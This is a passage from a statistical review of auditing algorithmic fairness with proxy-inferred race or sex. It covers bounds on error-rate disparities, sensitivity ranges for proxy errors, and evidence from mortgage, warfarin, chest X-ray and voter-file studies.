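When each racial group was compared with the other two combined, every range contained the true disparity, but the ranges were wide, and none ruled out a disparity of zero at the 5% significance level. They were wide because the proxies were too weak. Sampling error added little to the width, even with fewer than 15,000 applications. County was more informative about race than income was, and adding income to county barely narrowed the ranges. None of the proxies predicted approval well.

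The researchers then added a smoothness assumption for the proxy based on income alone. It requires that the racial make-up of approved applicants, and of refused ones, change only gradually with income. If $z$ and $z'$ are two incomes, the condition is

$$|P(A=a\mid\hat{Y},z)-P(A=a\mid\hat{Y},z')|\le d(z,z')$$

where $d$ is a distance that the analyst scales to make the assumption stricter or looser. Kallus and colleagues made it as strict as they could without contradicting the data. The remaining possibilities were that White applicants had a higher approval rate than Black applicants or about the same one. The size of that gap was still unclear, as was the direction of the gap between White and Asian or Pacific Islander applicants. Since a looser version would have excluded less, this is the most that smoothness could contribute here.

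When three groups are compared at once, the disparities constrain one another, because the same approved applicant can't count towards both the Black and the Asian approval rate. A pair of limits can't describe this, so the researchers computed a region of possible pairs of disparities. They chose many weighted combinations of the two disparities, found the largest possible value of each by linear programming, and used these values to outline the region.

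The other dataset covered 4,891 White, Black and Asian patients taking warfarin, a drug against blood clots whose correct dose varies greatly between patients. Each patient's best dose was known because physicians had adjusted it over several weeks. The researchers trained a model to recommend either a high dose, above 35 mg a week, or a low one. They compared true positive rates, here the share of patients needing a high dose for whom the model recommended one. The true positive rate is 100% minus the false negative rate, so disparities in the two rates have the same size and opposite signs. The researchers used half of the patients as the audit data and the other half to estimate the relationship between race and the proxies.

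Here the proxies were much better. Variants of two genes, CYP2C9 and VKORC1, are closely related to both race and the right dose. Using these variants as the proxy was enough to establish that Asian patients had a lower true positive rate than the other patients. Neither the variants nor a list of current medications was enough alone to establish the direction of the disparity between Black patients and the rest, or between White patients and the rest. Combining the two proxies narrowed the ranges considerably and established, at the 95% confidence level, that Black patients had a higher rate than the rest. The direct comparison of Black and White patients remained unresolved with every proxy.

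The warfarin audit shows that limits without further assumptions can establish a disparity in error rates, but it had unusual advantages. Few auditors have genetic data, and the dosing model used the genes and medications as inputs, so the proxies predicted both its recommendations and the patients' race. Surname and address are unlikely to predict both.

### A worst case from the proxy's error rate

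The limits above require a group probability for every value of the proxy information. That is impractical when the information is an image, since no two patients have the same X-ray. Bharti, Yi and Sulam (2023), in *Estimating and Controlling for Equalized Odds via Sensitive Attribute Predictors*, give a bound for proxies that assign each person a label. The only facts it requires about the proxy's accuracy are $U_1$, the proportion of all people whom the proxy wrongly labels as members of the group, and $U_0$, the proportion of all people whom it wrongly labels as non-members. The bound applies to equalized odds, which requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates across groups.

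In the earlier example, 1,000 of the 10,000 residents have the condition. Suppose the proxy labels 260 of these patients as members of group $a$, of whom the model missed 120, and the other 740 as non-members, of whom the model missed 180. The measured disparity is 21.8 points, as before. Suppose also that the proxy mislabels only 40 of the 10,000 residents, 20 in each direction. In the worst case, all 40 are patients. If the model caught the 20 wrongly labeled as members and missed the 20 wrongly labeled as non-members, correcting the labels gives group $a$ 140 missed patients out of 260 and everyone else 160 out of 740, a disparity of 32.2 points. If the model instead missed the first 20 and caught the second 20, the corrected disparity is 11.4 points.

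In general, let $\hat r_1$ be the proportion of all people who have the condition and carry the label of member, and let $\hat\alpha_1$ be the true positive rate among them. Let $\hat r_0$ and $\hat\alpha_0$ be the same quantities for people with the label of non-member, and let $\Delta U=U_0-U_1$. The theorem of Bharti and colleagues is that the gap in true positive rates is at most

$$\max\{|B+C_0|,\ |B-C_1|\}$$

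where

$$B=\frac{\hat r_1\hat\alpha_1}{\hat r_1+\Delta U}-\frac{\hat r_0\hat\alpha_0}{\hat r_0-\Delta U},\qquad C_i=U_i\left(\frac{1}{\hat r_1+\Delta U}+\frac{1}{\hat r_0-\Delta U}\right)$$

In the example, $\Delta U$ is 0, so $B$ is the measured gap, 0.538 − 0.757 = −0.218. $C_0$ and $C_1$ are both 0.002 × (1/0.026 + 1/0.074) = 0.104, and the bound is 0.322. For the gap in false positive rates, the auditor does the same calculation among people without the condition.

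The bound grows quickly with the proxy's error. If the proxy were wrong about 2% of residents, 100 in each direction, the worst case would be 73.8 points, although the measured gap would still be 21.8. The worst case is this large because 200 mistakes, though only 2% of the 10,000 residents, are many relative to the 1,000 patients. The bound is tightest when the condition is common and neither group is small, because this makes the fractions in $C_i$ small.

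The theorem depends on an assumption that the auditor can check:

$$\frac{U_i}{\hat r_i}\le\hat\alpha_i\le1-\frac{U_i}{\hat r_i}\qquad\text{for } i=0,1$$

For each label, the number of people who wrongly carry it must not exceed either the number of patients with that label whom the model caught or the number it missed. Otherwise, the labeling mistakes can't all fall in the cell where they would distort the result most. In the example, the smallest of these counts is the 120 missed patients labeled as members, so the assumption holds with 20 or 100 mistakes in each direction but not with 150. A more accurate model makes the assumption harder to satisfy because it leaves fewer people in the cells where it was wrong.

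Bharti and colleagues ran into this problem with Californian census data. Their model predicted whether people on low incomes had public health insurance, and the proxy predicted their sex. The proxy was very accurate, but the model had so few false positives that the assumption failed for false positive rates. They could bound only the gap in true positive rates.

The method was better suited to a collection of 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients. One model predicted whether an X-ray showed any abnormal finding, and a second predicted the patient's sex from the image with an error of 2.3%. Before correction, the worst-case gap in true positive rates between the sexes was about 10 percentage points. The researchers then adjusted the first model's predictions to make the worst-case gap as small as possible, which reduced it to 6 points and slightly lowered accuracy. They could guarantee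 this figure without using the patients' recorded sex, provided the proxy's error rates were right.

An alternative is to adjust a model until its error rates are equal across the proxy's labels. Bharti and colleagues prove that this minimises the worst-case gap between the true groups if the proxy makes equally many mistakes in each direction, but not otherwise. They simulated 1,000 models with a proxy that was wrong about 4% of people. When the mistakes were balanced, this adjustment did as well as their own. When all the mistakes ran in one direction, it increased the worst-case gap in false positive rates, even though an audit based on the proxy's labels would have found no gap.

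### When the proxy's accuracy comes from another population

The limits of Kallus and colleagues and the bound of Bharti and colleagues both use the proxy's accuracy in data where the group is known, and both assume that this accuracy is the same in the audited population. The limits require the group's share among people with the same proxy information to be equal in the two populations. The populations may otherwise differ, so an audit may cover more people from one neighbourhood than the census does. The bound requires the two error proportions $U_0$ and $U_1$ to be the same in both populations. The mistakes may be divided in any way between people with and without the condition, since the bound already allows for the worst division.

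If the assumption fails, the true value can lie outside the limits. In the two-part example, suppose that 70% of the 280 people belong to group $a$, rather than the 80% the proxy gives. The group then has 196 members among them and 232 in all. The other 84 people are outsiders, so the minimum number of missed members is 56 instead of 84. The correct limits are 56/232 and 176/232, or 24.1% and 75.9%. An auditor who trusted the proxy would report 32.3% to 67.7% and wrongly exclude a rate of 25%.

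The experiments described above can't show how often this happens, because each used two datasets from the same population. In the mortgage study, the audit data were a random sample of the data that supplied the proxy probabilities. In the warfarin study, the two datasets were random halves of a single dataset. Bharti and colleagues list the case where the populations differ as a problem for future work.

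### Trying every compatible population

In *Beyond Internal Data*, Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) consider data sources whose variables only partly overlap. Their example is a bank whose model uses savings and occupation to decide on loans. The bank's data contain both variables but not ethnicity, while the census contains occupation and ethnicity but not savings. Occupation, the shared variable, acts as the proxy.

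The method treats all three variables as binary, so there are eight combinations of savings, occupation and ethnicity. The census fixes how many people of each ethnicity work in each occupation, and the bank's data fix the proportion with high savings within each occupation. That leaves one unknown number for each occupation, the free cell of a table like the one at the start of this section. The method tries 100 values for each of the two numbers, which gives up to 10,000 candidate populations, and keeps those without negative cells. It then calculates the fairness metric for each one and reports the lowest, highest and average values.

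To test the method, Ramineni and colleagues generated 1,000 random populations, each with a random model. They paired each one with 25 versions of the two data sources, one that matched perfectly and 24 with distortions. The range contained the true value in all 25,000 cases. But the range for the difference in approval rates between two groups averaged 56.9 percentage points wide, and a range that wide will often include zero. Because the populations were random, the shared variable had no particular connection with group membership. A proxy chosen for its connection with race could give a narrower range.

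The average over all compatible populations is not a safe substitute for the range, even though it looks more precise. Across the 25,000 cases, it differed from the true disparity by only −0.002 on average because overestimates and underestimates cancelled out. But the standard deviation of the differences was 0.151, so an auditor, who has only one case, could easily be wrong by 15 percentage points.

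The width of the range hardly changed as the mismatch between the sources increased. This offers limited reassurance, because the researchers measured the mismatch by how far the sources disagreed about the shared variable, such as the mix of occupations. The method takes that mix from the census and uses the bank's data only for savings within each occupation, so a different mix at the bank does no harm in itself. The range could miss the truth if people in the same occupation had different savings at the bank than in the wider population.

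A wide range can still support a conclusion if all of it lies on one side of a threshold. Ramineni and colleagues also applied the method to a standard dataset of 45,222 people with known income and sex. They calculated the disparate impact ratio, which is the rate of favourable predictions in the disadvantaged group divided by the rate in the advantaged group. Every population compatible with the incomplete sources gave a ratio below 0.8, the level below which the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission sees a possible sign of discrimination. The researchers also tried two methods that produce a single estimate by assuming a particular relationship between the variables. On data about criminal reoffending, both came within 0.001 of the true ratio. On the income data, one was off by 0.047 and the other by 0.162. An auditor with only the incomplete sources could not have known whether the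 estimates were accurate.

The restriction to three binary variables is severe. Each additional binary variable doubles the number of combinations, so there are soon too many populations to try, and real proxies such as surname have many thousands of values. When there are only two groups, the formulas of Kallus and colleagues avoid the search by giving the limits for each proxy value directly. Ramineni and colleagues also tested only metrics based on selection rates. For a false negative rate, the compatible populations would have to include the true outcome as a fourth variable.

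## Which values can the unknown errors take?

Each set of limits in the previous section depends on assuming either that the proxy is calibrated or that its accuracy in one population carries over to another. The method of Wastvedt and colleagues needs neither assumption, but the auditor has to choose which values of $\epsilon$ and $\epsilon'$ to try. Observed data cannot determine parameters of this kind but can sometimes rule out particular combinations, as Gerlach-Wood, Tilling and colleagues (2025) explain in *Quantitative bias analysis for mismeasured variables in health research*, a review of epidemiological software. The remaining values form the feasible range, within which the auditor uses judgement to select a narrower assumed range.

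### The feasible range

Group $a$'s true share of the missed is $\bar\pi-\epsilon$, and its true share of the caught is $\bar\pi'-\epsilon'$. Both shares lie between 0 and 1, so

$$\bar\pi-1\le\epsilon\le\bar\pi,\qquad \bar\pi'-1\le\epsilon'\le\bar\pi'$$

In the medical example, the average probabilities are 0.40 and 0.20, so $\epsilon$ lies between −0.60 and 0.40, and $\epsilon'$ between −0.80 and 0.20. At $\epsilon=-0.60$, everyone the model missed belongs to group $a$, and at $\epsilon=0.40$, no one does. Each range is always 1 wide, so a different proxy would shift the ranges, but even an excellent one would not narrow them.

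These limits allow any false negative rate from 0 to 100%. The group's rate is 0 when $\epsilon$ is 0.40 and $\epsilon'$ is below 0.20, because the group then has no missed members. It is 100% when $\epsilon'$ is 0.20 and $\epsilon$ is below 0.40, because the group then has no caught members. If $\epsilon$ is 0.40 and $\epsilon'$ is 0.20, nobody with the condition belongs to the group, so the rate is undefined. An auditor who tried every feasible pair would therefore learn nothing about the rate, which is why the method needs an assumed range for the errors.

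In some other problems, the observed counts narrow the possible error rates much more. *The Role of AI-Based Software BrainScan* evaluates a program that looks for strokes on head scans, and considers how often the doctors' reference diagnosis might be wrong. Of nine combinations of assumed error rates, six produced negative numbers of patients, which is impossible. The program had flagged only 2 of the 1,218 scans that the doctors called negative. If the doctors had overlooked many strokes, the program should have flagged more of those scans, so the doctors' sensitivity had to be above about 98.3%. A fairness audit can't narrow the error rates in this way, because nothing in the test data records how group membership relates to the model's mistakes.

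More information about the proxy would narrow the ranges. In the version of the example where 280 patients have a proxy probability of 80% and 720 have one of 5%, if the proxy is calibrated among patients, between 84 and 176 of the 300 missed patients belong to group $a$, so $\epsilon$ lies between −0.19 and 0.12. Without calibration, the range is again −0.60 to 0.40.

### The group's share ties the errors together

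The auditor may also know $p$, the group's share of all people with the condition, from outside the audit. The derivation of the bias formula linked $p$ to the two errors through an identity:

$$p=E[\pi\mid h_1=1]-\nu\,\epsilon-(1-\nu)\,\epsilon'$$

The first term is the share the proxy implies, 26.0% in the example. If the auditor knows $p$, only the pairs of errors on one straight line are consistent with it. For $p=26\%$ the line is $0.3\,\epsilon+0.7\,\epsilon'=0$, so for every percentage point by which the proxy overstates the group's share among the missed, it must understate the share among the caught by 0.43 points.

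Wastvedt and colleagues choose $p$ separately from the ranges of $\epsilon$ and $\epsilon'$, without imposing this link. The table shows what difference the link makes when the auditor assumes both errors lie within ±0.05.

| Treatment of $p$ | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| $p$ follows from the errors | 105/280 = 37.5% | 135/240 = 56.3% |
| $p$ stays at 26%, identity ignored | 36.8% | 55.5% |
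| $p$ equals 26%, identity imposed | 105/260 = 40.4% | 135/260 = 51.9% |

The numerators and denominators of the fractions are numbers of patients. With $\epsilon=+0.05$ and $\epsilon'=-0.05$, group $a$ makes up 35% of the 300 missed patients and 25% of the 700 caught, or 105 + 175 = 280 patients. The second row comes from the bias formula with $p$ fixed at 0.26. Its lowest rate, 36.8%, differs from both 105/280 (37.5%) and 105/260 (40.4%), and no group of patients with these errors could have that rate.

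For errors this small, the formula is off by less than one percentage point at each end of the range, but the discrepancy grows with the errors. If the auditor allows ±0.15, the range is 23.4% to 82.5% when $p$ follows from the errors, while the formula with a fixed $p$ gives 18.2% to 74.1%.

The bigger problem in the second row is that the auditor knows $p$ but gains almost nothing from it. Imposing the identity narrows the range from 18.8 points to 11.5. Along the line, the group's rate is $\nu(\bar\pi-\epsilon)/p$, so each point of $\epsilon$ changes the rate by $\nu/p$, or 1.15 points.

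The identity also limits when an auditor can use a shortcut from Wastvedt and colleagues, who recommend calculating only two pairs: the smallest $\epsilon$ with the largest $\epsilon'$, and the reverse. The shortcut is valid if $p$ follows from the errors, because the group's true rate falls as $\epsilon$ increases and rises as $\epsilon'$ increases. But those two pairs imply that the group has 240 or 280 patients. If the auditor knows that the group has 260, the pairs to use are the two points where the line leaves the assumed range.

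An approximate value of $p$ may narrow the range only a little, or not at all. If the auditor knows only that $p$ is between 25% and 27%, the rate can be anywhere from 38.9% to 54.0%. If $p$ can be anywhere from 24% to 28%, the range is 37.5% to 56.3%, as in the first row, because the two extreme cases there have shares of exactly 28% and 24%. Without an assumed range for the errors, even an exact $p$ of 26% leaves every rate from 0 to 100% possible, as in the previous section.

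But an outside value of $p$ can show that an assumed range is too narrow. Errors within ±0.05 can only produce a group share between 21% and 31%. Suppose a reliable study of the same population puts the share at 34%. Then at least one of the two errors must be larger than 5 points, and the auditor has to widen the range. If the study covers a different population, that difference may explain the mismatch instead.

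### Errors cancel across groups

For each person, the proxy probabilities of all the groups add up to 1. So do the true memberships, since everyone belongs to exactly one group. The errors for that person therefore add up to zero, and so do the average errors in each cell:

$$\sum_k\epsilon_k=0,\qquad\sum_k\epsilon'_k=0$$

Kallus and colleagues build the equivalent condition into their limits at every value of the proxy. In a sensitivity analysis it is easy to overlook, because the auditor usually sets the ranges one group at a time. Suppose that the range for group $k$ in a given cell runs from $L_k$ to $U_k$. The error for group $a$ can't be larger than the other groups together can offset, so its range is really

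$$\max\Big(L_a,\,-\sum_{k\ne a}U_k\Big)\ \le\ \epsilon_a\ \le\ \min\Big(U_a,\,-\sum_{k\ne a}L_k\Big)$$

If every group has the same range, such as ±5 percentage points, the condition doesn't narrow any of them, because a single other group can offset the whole error. It does narrow the largest group's range if the auditor allows an error of the same percentage of each group's share and that group makes up more than half of the cell. For example, allowing 10% would give a group with an 80% share a range of ±8 points. The other groups make up the remaining 20% and can offset only 2 points, so the large group's range is ±2 points.

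The medical example has such a majority. Everyone outside group $a$ has an average probability of 60% among the missed and 80% among the caught. An allowance of 10% permits errors of ±6 and ±8 points for them, and ±4 and ±2 points for group $a$. If the auditor ignores the condition that the two sets of errors must mirror each other, the false negative rate of everyone else ranges from 20.8% to 28.2%. Applying the condition narrows that range to 22.6–26.0%, and the range for the disparity from 13.0–30.3 points to 15.2–28.5 points.

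With three or more groups, the condition also excludes combinations of errors that are possible one at a time. If each of three groups has a range of ±0.05, the proxy could understate any one of them by 5 points among the missed, but it couldn't understate all three at once. A chart with a separate interval for each group doesn't show this, so a reader who picks one value from each interval may get a set of rates that no population could have. Comparing just two groups is safe when the ranges in points are equal, because an overstatement of one can offset an understatement of the other and leave the third group's error at zero.

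### Reading a contour plot

Wastvedt and colleagues suggest exploring the possible errors with a contour plot. Each point on the plot is a pair of errors, and each line joins pairs that give the same bias. They colour the plot so that the largest biases in either direction stand out, and limit each group's plot to its own feasible range. The grid below is a coarse version for group $a$ in the medical example, showing the bias in percentage points, with $p$ determined by the errors.

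| | $\epsilon=-0.10$ | $-0.05$ | $0$ | $+0.05$ | $+0.10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\epsilon'=+0.10$ | −22.0 | −19.7 | −17.0 | −13.8 | −10.1 |
| $\epsilon'=+0.05$ | −12.7 | −10.1 | −7.2 | −3.8 | 0 |
| $\epsilon'=0$ | −5.6 | −2.9 | 0 | +3.3 | +7.0 |
| $\epsilon'=-0.05$ | 0 | +2.6 | +5.5 | +8.7 | +12.2 |
| $\epsilon'=-0.10$ | +4.5 | +7.0 | +9.8 | +12.8 | +16.2 |

The zeros lie on a diagonal that rises from left to right. The weighted estimate is too low above the diagonal and too high below it. An auditor who assumes errors within ±0.05 looks only at the nine central cells, where the extreme values are −10.1 at the upper left and +8.7 at the lower right.

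The values change faster down a column than along a row, so in this example the auditor would gain more from learning about the caught cases than about the missed ones.

All the contours are straight lines that meet at (0.40, 0.20), where the group has no members. This is because the group's rate depends only on the ratio of its true shares in the two cells, and that ratio is constant along any line through this point. If the auditor uses the bias formula with a fixed $p$, the contours are parallel instead. The zero line is the same in both versions.

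The line of pairs that match a known $p$ slopes the other way, from upper left to lower right. It crosses the contours, so a pair can match $p$ without lying on the zero line.

A useful addition to the map is the line where group $a$ and everyone else have equal false negative rates. The rates are equal when the group's true share is the same among the missed as among the caught, which requires $\epsilon-\epsilon'=\bar\pi-\bar\pi'$, or 0.20 in the example. Errors within ±0.05 can differ by at most 0.10, so they can't remove the disparity. Errors of ±0.10 are just large enough to remove it. In the bottom right cell, a bias of 16.2 points means a true rate of 30%, the same as the overall rate. Gerlach-Wood and colleagues call finding where the disparity disappears a tipping point analysis, and recommend it when little is known about plausible values. The auditor doesn't have to choose a range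 beforehand, but someone still has to judge whether errors of 10 points in opposite directions are credible.

### Percentage points or percentages

A range in percentage points allows a much larger relative error for small groups than for large ones. In the main simulations of Wastvedt and colleagues, each of two groups makes up roughly half of the population. With a range of ±0.03, the proxy could put a group with a true share of 50% anywhere between 47% and 53%, a relative error of up to 6%. American Indian and Alaska Native people make up only 0.7% of the health insurance sample that the researchers use for comparison. If their average proxy probability is also 0.7%, then $\epsilon$ can't exceed +0.007, and a value of −0.03 would mean a true share of 3.7%, more than five times the estimate.

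A range in percent avoids this. Suppose the auditor allows an error of up to a fraction $r$ of the average probability in each cell. The group's odds of being missed (missed members divided by caught members) are then within a factor of $(1+r)/(1-r)$ of the weighted estimate. For $r=10\%$, the factor is 1.22. Group $a$ has estimated odds of 120/140, or 0.86, so its true odds are between 0.70 and 1.05, and its false negative rate is between 41.2% and 51.2%.

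The factor doesn't depend on the size of the group, so using the same percentage for every group assumes that the proxy is equally accurate for all of them in relative terms. That is doubtful for BISG, which identifies the smallest groups least well. Wastvedt and colleagues acknowledge that these groups need ranges that are wide relative to their size, and that the analysis may then be of limited use for them.

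### Where the numbers can come from

*A roadmap for systematic identification and analysis of multiple biases* (2025) lists the usual sources of values for parameters that can't be estimated from the data: external data, the research literature, expert opinion and validation samples. In a fairness audit, these sources inform different unknowns.

Published prevalence figures can help estimate $p$, but not $\epsilon$ or $\epsilon'$ separately. Suppose group $a$ is 20% of the population, and 14% of its members have the condition, against 10% of everyone else. Its share of the patients is then 0.028/(0.028 + 0.080), or 25.9%. Medical studies of small groups are rarely that precise. If the group's prevalence could be anywhere from 12% to 16%, $p$ could be anywhere from 23.1% to 28.6%, which is too wide to narrow the range in the example. Some groups have no usable figure, which is why Wastvedt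 and colleagues left two groups out of their case study. The approach also doesn't suit metrics such as the positive predictive value, whose denominator is the set of people this particular model flags, because no published study will have counted them by race.

Only a validation sample, in which the auditor finds out the true group of some people, measures both errors directly. It has to include enough people from each cell. A random sample of 100 patients in the example would contain only about 30 whom the model missed.

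Even 100 missed patients would be too few to estimate $\epsilon$ precisely. If the proxy is roughly calibrated, the variance of one person's error is $\pi(1-\pi)$. In the version of the example with probabilities of 80% and 5%, this variance averages 0.10 among the missed patients, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.32. The 95% margin of error for $\epsilon$ is then about ±6 points, wider than the ±5 that the auditor might have assumed without a survey. Reducing the margin to ±2 points would require about 960 missed patients.

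The sample must also resemble the people in the audit. *Estimation and inference for causal spillover effects in egocentric-network randomized trials* (2023), which addresses a similar problem, requires the error parameters to be the same in the validation study as in the main study, where no one can estimate them. A random subset of the audited people meets this condition if everyone responds. Volunteers may not meet it, nor may a sample from another hospital, particularly if that hospital's patients live in neighbourhoods where addresses are more or less informative about race.

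When no such sample exists, auditors can still use expert judgement. *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis* proposes that experts first go through a checklist of possible sources of bias, then mark a range for the size of each one. *Routine Antenatal Anti-D Prophylaxis in Women Who Are Rh(D) Negative*, a meta-analysis of a treatment for pregnant women, followed this pattern. The assessors first agreed whether each bias was additive or proportional, a choice much like the one between points and percentages. Each then independently marked a range that they thought twice as likely to contain the true bias as not. Such a range is narrower than the 95% interval many readers would expect, so an auditor who uses this procedure should report which probability the experts had in mind.

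The difficulty in a fairness audit is that few experts have an opinion about the average error of a proxy among false negatives. For a similar case, in which the parameters have no intuitive values, *Quantitative bias analyses to address measurement error in time-to-event endpoints* recommends simulation to convert what experts do know into the parameters. Here simple algebra is enough. A doctor might be able to say how much more often the model misses members of group $a$ than other patients with similar names and addresses. If the proxy is calibrated among patients and this gap is $g$ at every value of the proxy, then

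$$\nu\,\epsilon=-\,g\;E[\pi(1-\pi)\mid h_1=1]$$

In the version with probabilities of 80% and 5%, $\pi(1-\pi)$ averages 0.079 over all 1,000 patients. A gap of 10 points therefore means that the group has 7.9 more missed members than the proxy implies, so $\epsilon$ is −0.026, $\epsilon'$ is +0.011, and the true false negative rate is 49.2%. If the gap could be 10 points in either direction, the rate is between 43.1% and 49.2%. The conversion also works in reverse. With a calibrated proxy, a hand-picked range of ±0.05 for $\epsilon$ amounts to allowing a gap of 19 points between similar patients.

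The auditor can give the errors a probability distribution instead of a range, to express the view that some values are more likely than others. The distribution has to describe how $\epsilon$ and $\epsilon'$ vary together, because drawing them independently would produce many pairs that contradict a known $p$.

### Why a correct total is not enough

The easiest check on a proxy is to add up its probabilities and compare the sum with a known total for the group. A close match does not show that $\epsilon$ and $\epsilon'$ are small, because a proxy that is calibrated among patients always matches the total and can still be wrong in both cells. In the earlier case where group $a$ made up 47% of the missed and 17% of the caught, the total matched exactly, yet the weighted estimate was 8.1 points too low.

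A mismatch in the totals is more informative than a match, because the error in the total is a weighted average of the two cell errors. If the total is off by 3 points, at least one cell must be off by 3 points or more. Totals can therefore show that an assumed range for the cell errors is too narrow, but they can't show that it is wide enough.

A match is even less reassuring when someone has adjusted the proxy to produce it. McCartan and colleagues advise analysts to replace the national racial distribution in BISG with that of the population under study, if they know it. *A calibrated BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (2023) goes further and uses raking, which rescales the probabilities until they reproduce known totals for race and for combinations of surname and place. Both steps can improve the probabilities. But neither uses the model's predictions or the true outcomes,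 so neither can correct a proxy that understates the group's share of the people the model misses and overstates its share of those the model catches.

Calibration across a whole population also doesn't show that a proxy is calibrated within each cell. *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* (2026) found five methods reasonably well calibrated over all the voters it studied, but described calibration as "an aggregate-level property". To apply such a result to the cells, an auditor has to assume that the proxy's errors are unrelated to the outcome and to the model's mistakes. In their case study, Wastvedt and colleagues explicitly make part of this assumption, that the errors are the same for people with and without the disease.

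The auditor also cannot obtain a range for $\epsilon$ from the proxy probabilities themselves. Repeatedly assigning each person a group at random according to these probabilities, and seeing how much the results vary, measures only uncertainty about individuals and assumes that the average error in each cell is zero. Uncertainty about individuals averages out in large samples. In the example with probabilities of 80% and 5%, the group's share of the 300 missed patients would vary by about ±3.6 points around 40%, but with 100 times as many patients it would vary by only ±0.36 points.

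*Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) tested intervals of this kind on voters in two US states, using 500 random assignments of race. The intervals were narrow, with a standard error of about 1.7 points for the geographic outcomes, but they contained the true racial gap in only 5 of 12 geographic comparisons. They contained it in none of the 6 comparisons for party registration, where the estimates were off by 24.5 points on average.

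## How large are proxy errors where the true group is known?

Some datasets contain people's self-reported race along with the names and addresses that a proxy uses. Voter files in Florida, Georgia and North Carolina are the largest examples, and US mortgage records are another. Researchers can use these datasets to compare a proxy with the truth, which gives auditors evidence about which values of $\epsilon$ and $\epsilon'$ are credible. But most of these comparisons measure something easier than $\epsilon$, such as how well the proxy ranks individuals or whether it gets a group's total right.

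### Accuracy by group, and why it does not give ε

The usual measure of proxy accuracy is the AUC (area under the curve), which health researchers also call the C statistic or concordance. It is the probability that the proxy gives a randomly chosen member of a group a higher probability of belonging to the group than a randomly chosen non-member. A perfect proxy scores 1, and one no better than chance scores 0.5. For BISG, *Trends in medical debt in the United States* cites values of 0.95 for Hispanic people, 0.94 for Asian and Pacific Islander people, and 0.93 for both White and Black people.

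Proxies predict membership in smaller groups much less accurately. Branham, Finegold and colleagues (2022), in *Trends in Missing Race and Ethnicity Information After Imputation*, applied a modified BIFSG to the records of 24.4 million people who enrolled through HealthCare.gov, the US federal health insurance marketplace, and compared the results with the race that enrollees reported. The AUC was above 0.90 for each of the four largest groups, but only 0.62 for American Indian and Alaska Native people and 0.67 for multiracial people.

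An AUC of 0.93 does not imply a small $\epsilon$, because the AUC depends only on how the proxy ranks people. In the version of the medical example where 280 patients have a proxy probability of 80% and 720 have a probability of 5%, the AUC is 0.89 if those probabilities are right. Halving every probability leaves the ranking and the AUC unchanged, but it lowers the average among the missed patients from 40% to 20%, which moves $\epsilon$ by 20 points.

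Even if the probabilities are unchanged, the AUC contains no information about the model's mistakes. In that example, the AUC stays at 0.89 while $\epsilon$ can be anywhere from −0.19 to +0.12, depending on how many members of group $a$ the model missed. A proxy that gives everyone the group's overall share has an AUC of 0.5, but its average error across the population is zero.

These figures also describe only people who answered the question. Race was missing for 31.5% of the HealthCare.gov plans, or 22.2% after the researchers filled gaps with the same person's data from other years. Their estimates for the rest assume that people who don't answer resemble people with the same names and neighbourhoods who do.

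### Mortgages

The first comparisons of disparity estimates came out of a dispute about car loans. In 2013 US regulators brought a discrimination case against the lender Ally, and BISG supported what Chen and colleagues describe as a $98 million fine. Nobody could check the result directly because car lenders don't record race. Mortgage lenders do, so researchers could run the same analysis twice on mortgage data, once with BISG and once with reported race.

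Arthur Baines and Marsha Courchane, in a 2014 study for the American Financial Services Association, and Yan Zhang, in a 2018 paper in *Management Science*, compared proxy results with results based on the true group. Xin and colleagues summarise both as finding that BISG tends to overstate racial disparities. Critics of the car-loan cases took such results as evidence that the regulators had exaggerated the disparities.

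To explain the overstatement, Chen and colleagues used about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012. They classified each loan as approved or refused and used the applicant's reported race as the benchmark. The public file has no surnames, so their proxy was the racial make-up of adults in the applicant's census tract. In one Alabama tract, for example, every applicant was assigned an 86% probability of being White and a 10% probability of being Black.

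Using labels gave an estimated approval rate that was about right for White applicants but too low for Black and Hispanic applicants, which overstated the disparity. Raising the cut-off from 50% to 90% increased the overstatement and raised the share of unlabelled applicants from 6.5% to 63%. Weighting by the probabilities understated the disparities in the same data, because most people lived in tracts where White applicants had a higher approval rate than their Black or Hispanic neighbours.

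For Asian and Pacific Islander applicants, by contrast, labels could overstate or understate the disparity with White applicants, depending on the cut-off, and weights understated it only slightly. Chen and colleagues point out that this group lives in more mixed areas and is economically closer to White applicants.

The weighted estimator can have large errors in lending data. Fisher and colleagues built a partly simulated dataset from 2023 mortgage applications in Los Angeles and estimated the ratio of the Black approval rate to the White approval rate. When they used standard BISG probabilities as weights, the root-mean-square error in that ratio was 10.6 percentage points.

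### Small-business loans

Daniel Greenwald and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from the early mortgage studies in a 2024 paper in the *Journal of Financial Economics*. They studied applications from 2017 to 2019 on Lendio, an online marketplace for small-business loans. According to Fisher and colleagues, the gap in approval rates was 1.4 percentage points with BISG probabilities as weights and 2.3 points with the benchmark, an understatement of 43%. (The rounded figures give 39%.)

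The benchmark was a second set of probabilities, derived from images of the applicants, rather than self-reported race. Errors in these probabilities may also distort the 2.3 points, so the comparison measures how far two proxies disagree. Trusting the image more than the address is reasonable, but the 43% is less reliable than a figure from a voter file would be.

### How mislabelling mixes the groups

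Xin and colleagues give the most detailed account of what happens when labels replace reported race. They took 1,851,858 registered voters with driving licences from the 100 North Carolina ZIP codes with the most voters, and labelled each person with their most likely group under BIFSG. The table compares these labels with each voter's reported race.

| Reported group | Voters | With the correct label | With the label White | Error in the group's share of all voters (points) |
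|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1,238,168 | 91.0% | 91.0% | +3.8 |
| Black | 433,825 | 64.7% | 32.3% | −2.9 |
| Hispanic | 93,774 | 79.5% | 13.2% | +0.4 |
| Asian | 31,452 | 56.9% | 20.8% | −0.2 |
| Other | 54,639 | 13.4% | 41.5% | −1.0 |

Of the people labelled Black, 73.9% are Black, which the paper calls the "accuracy" for Black voters. But only 64.7% of Black voters are labelled Black. Overall, 81% of the labels are correct.

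The researchers used car insurance premiums as the outcome. They collected quotes for one standard driver with a clean record, good credit and a 2017 Honda Accord, and assigned each voter the average monthly quote for their ZIP code, age and gender. Racial differences in this premium can therefore come only from differences in ZIP code, age and gender.

If labelling errors are unrelated to premiums within each true group, a label's average premium is simply a mixture of the true groups' averages. Let $n_{k\to j}$ be the number of members of group $k$ with the label $j$, $\tilde n_j$ the number of people with that label, and $\beta_k$ the true average for group $k$. The average for label $j$ is then

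$$\tilde\beta_j=\frac{1}{\tilde n_j}\sum_k n_{k\to j}\,\beta_k$$

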